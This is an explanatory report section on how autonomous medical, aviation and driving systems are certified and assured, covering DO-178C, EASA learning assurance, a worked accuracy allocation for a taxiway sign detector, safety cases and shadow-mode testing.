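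### Acting without a clinician in 2026

Autonomous eye screening is now an established product. The maker of one system, IDx-DR, reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it. The company also accepts liability for the system's decisions, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The task suits autonomy fairly well, because a positive result leads only to an appointment with a specialist, and patients who test negative should return for another test.

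The use of AI to read chest X-rays is at an earlier stage. Oxipit's ChestLink was the first software to receive a European safety mark for reporting normal X-rays by itself. Nash and colleagues write that British law still requires a human to sign every report. They add that a patient with a normal X-ray may still need a scan, for example a lifelong smoker who has a cough and is losing weight. There is also no agreed rule on who is responsible for the software's errors. In a survey they cite, 80% of people supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

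The most disputed case is in Utah, which in January 2026 became the first American state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive state rules for promising technology. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (AP, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

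The chatbot, Doctronic, handles prescription renewals online. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that doctors were reviewing every order in the first phase, and that in July the company expected to move soon to fully automatic renewals. A board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme. The head of the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and 11 of that board's members asked the state in March to stop it, citing side effects and drug interactions. Some doctors who accept the idea of AI prescribing want such systems to pass tests as rigorous as those for a medical licence.

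Prescription renewals involve no specialist appointment that could catch a wrong answer before it affects the patient. They seem simpler than diagnoses because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but the dangerous requests are the few in which something has changed, such as a new medicine or failing kidneys.

The reviewed phase could provide useful evidence if it includes enough orders. If doctors checked 3,000 and found none harmful, the rule of three would put the rate of harmful orders below one in 1,000. That assumes the doctors notice every harmful order, which the mammogram experiment gives reason to doubt. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to one in 500. The company could measure the share they notice by mixing invented requests with known dangers into the orders they review and counting how many they stop.

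## Certification and safety cases

Nobody can measure a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour before an aircraft enters service, so for decades regulators have approved flight software by checking how carefully its makers specified, wrote and tested it. Regulators are now adapting this approach to machine-learning components. Makers of driverless cars rely more on safety cases, which combine many kinds of evidence in a single argument.

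### Rigour in proportion to harm

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Engineers work out the worst effect that a software failure could have. The severity of that effect sets the software's development assurance level, which determines how much checking the software needs.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Level |
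|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | A |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | B |
| Major | 10^-5 | C |
| Minor | 10^-3 | D |

To show that an aircraft meets the limit, engineers combine the failure rates of its hardware parts but include no failure rate for its software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's warning that reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software."

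At level A, developers write down everything the software should do, then refine this into requirements detailed enough to program from. They must trace all code back to a requirement, and every requirement to code and tests. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. Someone other than the author must check much of the work.

Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. Level A requires a strict form, modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers only if both main landing gear legs register the aircraft's weight. Three tests are enough: weight on both legs, weight only on the left and weight only on the right.

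A program can pass all three and still be dangerous. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software correctly followed a requirement of this kind, which delayed the thrust reversers and ground spoilers.

### Whether rigour works

Daniels and Tudor defend the DO-178C process by pointing to the record of DO-178B, the very similar previous edition. By 2021, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software developed to DO-178B failing to meet its requirements.

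If those jets had flown a billion hours, the rule of three would put the rate of such losses below 3 × 10^-9 per hour. That is close to aviation's strictest limit, but gathering the evidence would have required a billion hours of carrying passengers. The evidence also can't show how much the development process contributed, because no comparable fleet flew with less carefully developed software. Pilots and backup systems may also have prevented some accidents.

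The airliner record also leaves out accidents caused by bad requirements. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link and list four accidents in which the software worked as specified, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The record therefore offers least reassurance about requirements, which machine learning changes more than any other part of the work because training examples replace most of the detailed ones.

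Littlewood and Strigini thought that approving software on such grounds "falls far short of providing the assurance needed." Daniels and Tudor reply that nearly thirty years of service have shown the process to be sufficient. They are also sceptical of failure rates for software in general. A program that mishandles 29 February could run from 1 March 2016 for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. This is a good argument against trusting failure-free hours alone, but it doesn't show that a careful process would have caught the mistake.

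Direct experiments on rigour are scarce. In 2018 researchers at the University of Warwick planted 48 errors in six car functions and compared human review with two automated tools. All three methods found every planted error. The tool from D-RisQ, Tudor's company, was 60% to 80% faster and found another error that the researchers had not planted. The result suggests that automation makes rigorous checking faster, but it provides little evidence about failure rates in use.

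### Why each step fails for a trained network

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aircraft and equipment makers, explain what happens when developers apply these steps to a neural network.

Requirements tracing fails because training examples take the place of most detailed requirements, and no particular weight implements any one requirement.

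Full structural coverage is too easy to achieve for a neural network. An ordinary program has branches that run only in certain circumstances, so low coverage reveals untested code. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single image can give 100% coverage. A developer who has tested one runway in sunshine would get the same score as one who has tested thousands in fog.

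Moving the network to an aircraft adds another risk. Developers train it on powerful computers, using software that may be unsuitable for flight, then convert it to run on a much smaller computer. Slight differences in arithmetic between the two versions can change the network's outputs.

### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement learning assurance. The aim is to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. The work runs in this order:

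1. Engineers define the component's task, operating domain and required performance, using the safety targets of the whole system.
2. They collect and label data, check it for gaps and errors, and divide it into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. They train the model and keep records that link each version to its data and settings.
4. They test it on independent data, including noisy and unusual inputs, and put a bound on how much worse it may do on new inputs.
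5. They convert the model for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They install it and test the complete system against the original requirements.

Engineers draw ordinary development as a V, with design down one side and testing up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, making a W. EASA also expects developers to explain the component's outputs well enough for pilots and inspectors to use them, and to record data for accident investigators.

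The fourth step comes closest to providing a measured failure rate, but its bounds normally assume no distribution shift. The second step has to guard against that shift, which means much of the safety argument depends on whether engineers have listed the right conditions.

EASA's early guidance accepts only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It excludes assurance levels A and B, the two strictest. Developers can't avoid these limits by placing a network inside a larger system, because the network has to meet its assigned level in full.

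### Rules in draft

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. They set general standards for AI that assists or works with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had still not replied to them. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) gave its date as 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

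The guidance is changing faster than the rules. EASA (2026) invited comments until August 12 on new draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be far away or absent.

The FAA started from individual products. For each new product, the FAA and the applicant agree in an "issue paper" on what evidence will be enough. Under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA keeps existing processes wherever they work and begins with low-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Initial approvals cover only learned systems.

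Both regulators want a common standard, and a committee of industry and government experts has worked on one since 2019. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. A public consultation opened in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

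The first edition of the standard will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples, at level C or below. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The standard will therefore apply only where the worst effect of a failure is major or less severe. The limit for major failures is 10^-5 per flight hour, whereas ultra-high reliability begins at 10^-7.

The FAA also objects that the draft focuses on how developers build a model rather than how the finished model behaves. It wants applicants to set measurable requirements for properties such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The objection is sensible because a careful team can still train a bad model. But the limits on testing described earlier apply to these measurements too, so regulators will probably need requirements for both the development process and the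 model's behavior.

### What regulators have accepted so far

The clearest American case is a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace. It uses a small neural network in place of a slow calculation to suggest an efficient altitude, which the pilot can ignore. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at level D. Collins gave the FAA details of the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how such a network can comply. The network had to meet the same standard as ordinary level D software.

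In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first use would probably be runway-overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection. The company Daedalean has also tested landing guidance in a small jet. In September 2026 EASA showcased ten systems chosen from 50 entries. One was a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options, though its maker stresses that the pilot still decides.

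None of these examples gives a network sole control of something that could destroy an aircraft. Researchers used mathematical analysis to find unsafe cases in the ACAS Xu networks, but those networks were only prototypes.

### From a flight-hour target to a single image

Even at level D, a neural network needs an accuracy requirement. Pai (2025) derives one in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The network looks for the sign in camera images, and the system raises an alert if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 successive images.

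The pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway, so engineers class a missing alert as a minor failure. The allowed failure rate then falls or rises at each step.

| Step | Limit on failures |
|---|---|
| Minor failure condition | 10^-3 per flight hour |
| Average flight of four hours | 4 × 10^-3 per flight |
| Share given to signs the network misses | 4 × 10^-4 per flight |
| Two signs on an average flight | 2 × 10^-4 per sign |
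| Alert requires 6 detections in 12 images | 0.124 per image |
| With a safety margin | 0.1 per image |

Exposure enters through the number of signs. If a flight passed ten instead of two, the limit per sign would be five times stricter.

The pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's braking distance limit how many images of a sign the network gets. The system has to detect a sign from 85 metres away. At the top taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at about ten a second.

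The system misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If the chance of missing it in any one image is p, and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign is

P = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p at 0.1, P is 5 × 10^-5, four times better than the limit. With p at 0.124, P just reaches 2 × 10^-4. A network that fails on one image in ten can therefore meet the target, on paper.

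Pai also estimates how many test images this takes. The measured miss rate must be at most 0.1 and the true rate at most 0.124, a gap of 0.024. Allowing half that gap for sampling error, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, gives

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400 independent images

The assumption of independence is again the weak point, because the 12 images are nearly identical. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, and that the network misses one image in ten at random for all other signs. The miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.1%, but the system now misses about one sign in 950, which is five times the limit.

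Pai accepts that the images are not independent and argues that engineers may assume independence when setting requirements, but must test the network on real sequences of images to check that it meets them. By the rule of three, demonstrating the limit of 2 × 10^-4 takes 15,000 separate signs without a miss, which is a large but possible test.

If there were no pilot and a missed sign counted as hazardous, the limit per flight hour would fall from 10^-3 to 10^-7, and the limit per sign to 2 × 10^-8. The formula would then allow a miss rate of about 3% per image, a quarter of the earlier 12.4%, although the target would be 10,000 times stricter. Almost all the improvement would come from assuming independence. Testing the target directly would take 150 million signs. The allocation is believable for the real system mainly because a pilot is also watching.

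The example leaves out false alarms, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too lenient. Pilots who hear too many false warnings may start to ignore the true ones.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case sets out the reasoning for believing that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets." Evidence is a test result or other record that supports the claim. The argument explains why the evidence is a good reason to believe the claim. Many safety cases also list "defeaters", which are doubts that would weaken or overturn the conclusion if correct.

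Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes a safety case whose top claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Engineers divide this into smaller claims about the car's design and equipment, its behaviour in traffic, and its operation as a service, including problems such as stranded cars. They then check whether the smaller claims are enough to establish the top one and whether the evidence for each is sound.

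A small part of such a case might concern school buses. The details below are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses illegally |
| Evidence | 3,000 simulated encounters without a violation |
| Argument | The simulated encounters resemble those on the road, so the rule of three applies |
| Doubt about the evidence | The simulator may have recorded some violations as correct stops |
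| Doubt about the argument | Real buses may be harder to see, or a remote worker may wrongly tell the car to proceed |
| Doubt about the claim | Cars in service may already have passed several buses |

The claim is modest, since a fleet that met 500 stopped buses a day could break the law once every two days and still satisfy it. The last doubt is the most serious because it is based on actual driving. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the company said it had fixed the problem, so any safety case that relied on the fix needed revision.

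Several standards guide this work for cars.

| Standard | What it adds |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Deals with hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, with stricter work for greater risks |
| ISO 21448 | Deals with hazards when nothing is broken, such as a camera that cannot cope with low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Extends both to AI, including its data, training and monitoring in use |
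| UL 4600 | Lists what a safety case for a self-driving product must address, without setting a pass mark for performance |
| AMLAS | Gives a step-by-step method, from the University of York, for building the safety case of one learned component |

These make it harder to overlook a type of hazard and give a reviewer something specific to disagree with, but none of them provides a way to measure a very low failure rate.

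### The danger of arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, warned in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She preferred analysts to start by looking for ways the system could cause harm. She also complained that support for safety cases rested mostly on opinion and experience, with little measurement of whether they work.

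The usual example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people preparing it had largely assumed that an aircraft with over thirty years of service must be safe.

Supporters reply that the problem was how this case was made rather than the method itself. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and focused on risk. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that the people writing a case search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they resolved each one. An outside reviewer can also search for them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited third parties check the evidence, and that a shared registry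 keep each approved version so that oversight bodies can see what changed.

These remedies are reasonable, but they depend on how hard people look for problems. A company that wants to launch has little reason to look for doubts that would stop it. Process standards have the same weakness, since a team can complete every required review without noticing that a requirement is dangerous. No good comparison of accident rates shows which approach works better, so an approval that relies mainly on argument deserves less confidence than one backed by a long record of use.

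### Evidence from components without control

A developer can gather some of that record before launch by running a component in shadow mode. The component receives live sensor data and makes its decisions, but a person or another system does the driving, so the component's mistakes harm nobody.

The simplest analysis combines all the results into one success rate, which can hide a weakness in unusual conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method that keeps a separate estimate for each driving situation, such as a rainy night. It starts each count with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the estimated success rate is

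(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

This is a simple form of the Bayesian updating described earlier. If the car's estimated probability of rain is 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. To get an overall figure, the method weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 simulated trials in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates moved towards the right values. They then tested an object detector on 10,000 public road photographs, counting each labelled person as one trial.

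| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

Engineers cannot tell from the overall rate of 65% that performance is worse in fog. Separate estimates also let them adjust the overall rate for a new city. If a car there met a fifth of people in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days, the expected success rate would be 57%.

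Only 22 people appeared in the foggy photographs. If those were independent trials, the true success rate could be from about 8% to 45%, which is still clearly worse than on a clear day. But some photographs may show several of these people, which would make the range wider. Herd and colleagues recommend keeping the car out of such conditions or collecting more data in them.

Mislabeled test conditions can distort the estimate of a detector's performance. In one experiment, moving some clear-day results into the foggy group made the detector appear to perform better in fog. The effect was largest where there was little real data, which is also where a developer most needs a reliable estimate.

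The method has not yet been tested on a real fleet. The researchers used labeled photographs, while a shadow-mode fleet would need people or other software to decide what each car should have detected. Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, so if the component would have braked and the driver did not, the recording can't show how the cars behind would have reacted.

The failure rates are far from those that matter for safety. Many of the missed people may be distant or half hidden, and the method counts them the same as a pedestrian directly ahead. Showing that rates are low would also take a lot of data. Ten conditions such as light, weather and road type, each with three possible values, produce 59,049 situations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every one would take about 177 million failure-free trials, spread evenly. Developers could reduce that number by combining similar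 situations, but they would have to justify treating them as alike. A situation that nobody listed would still have no estimate.
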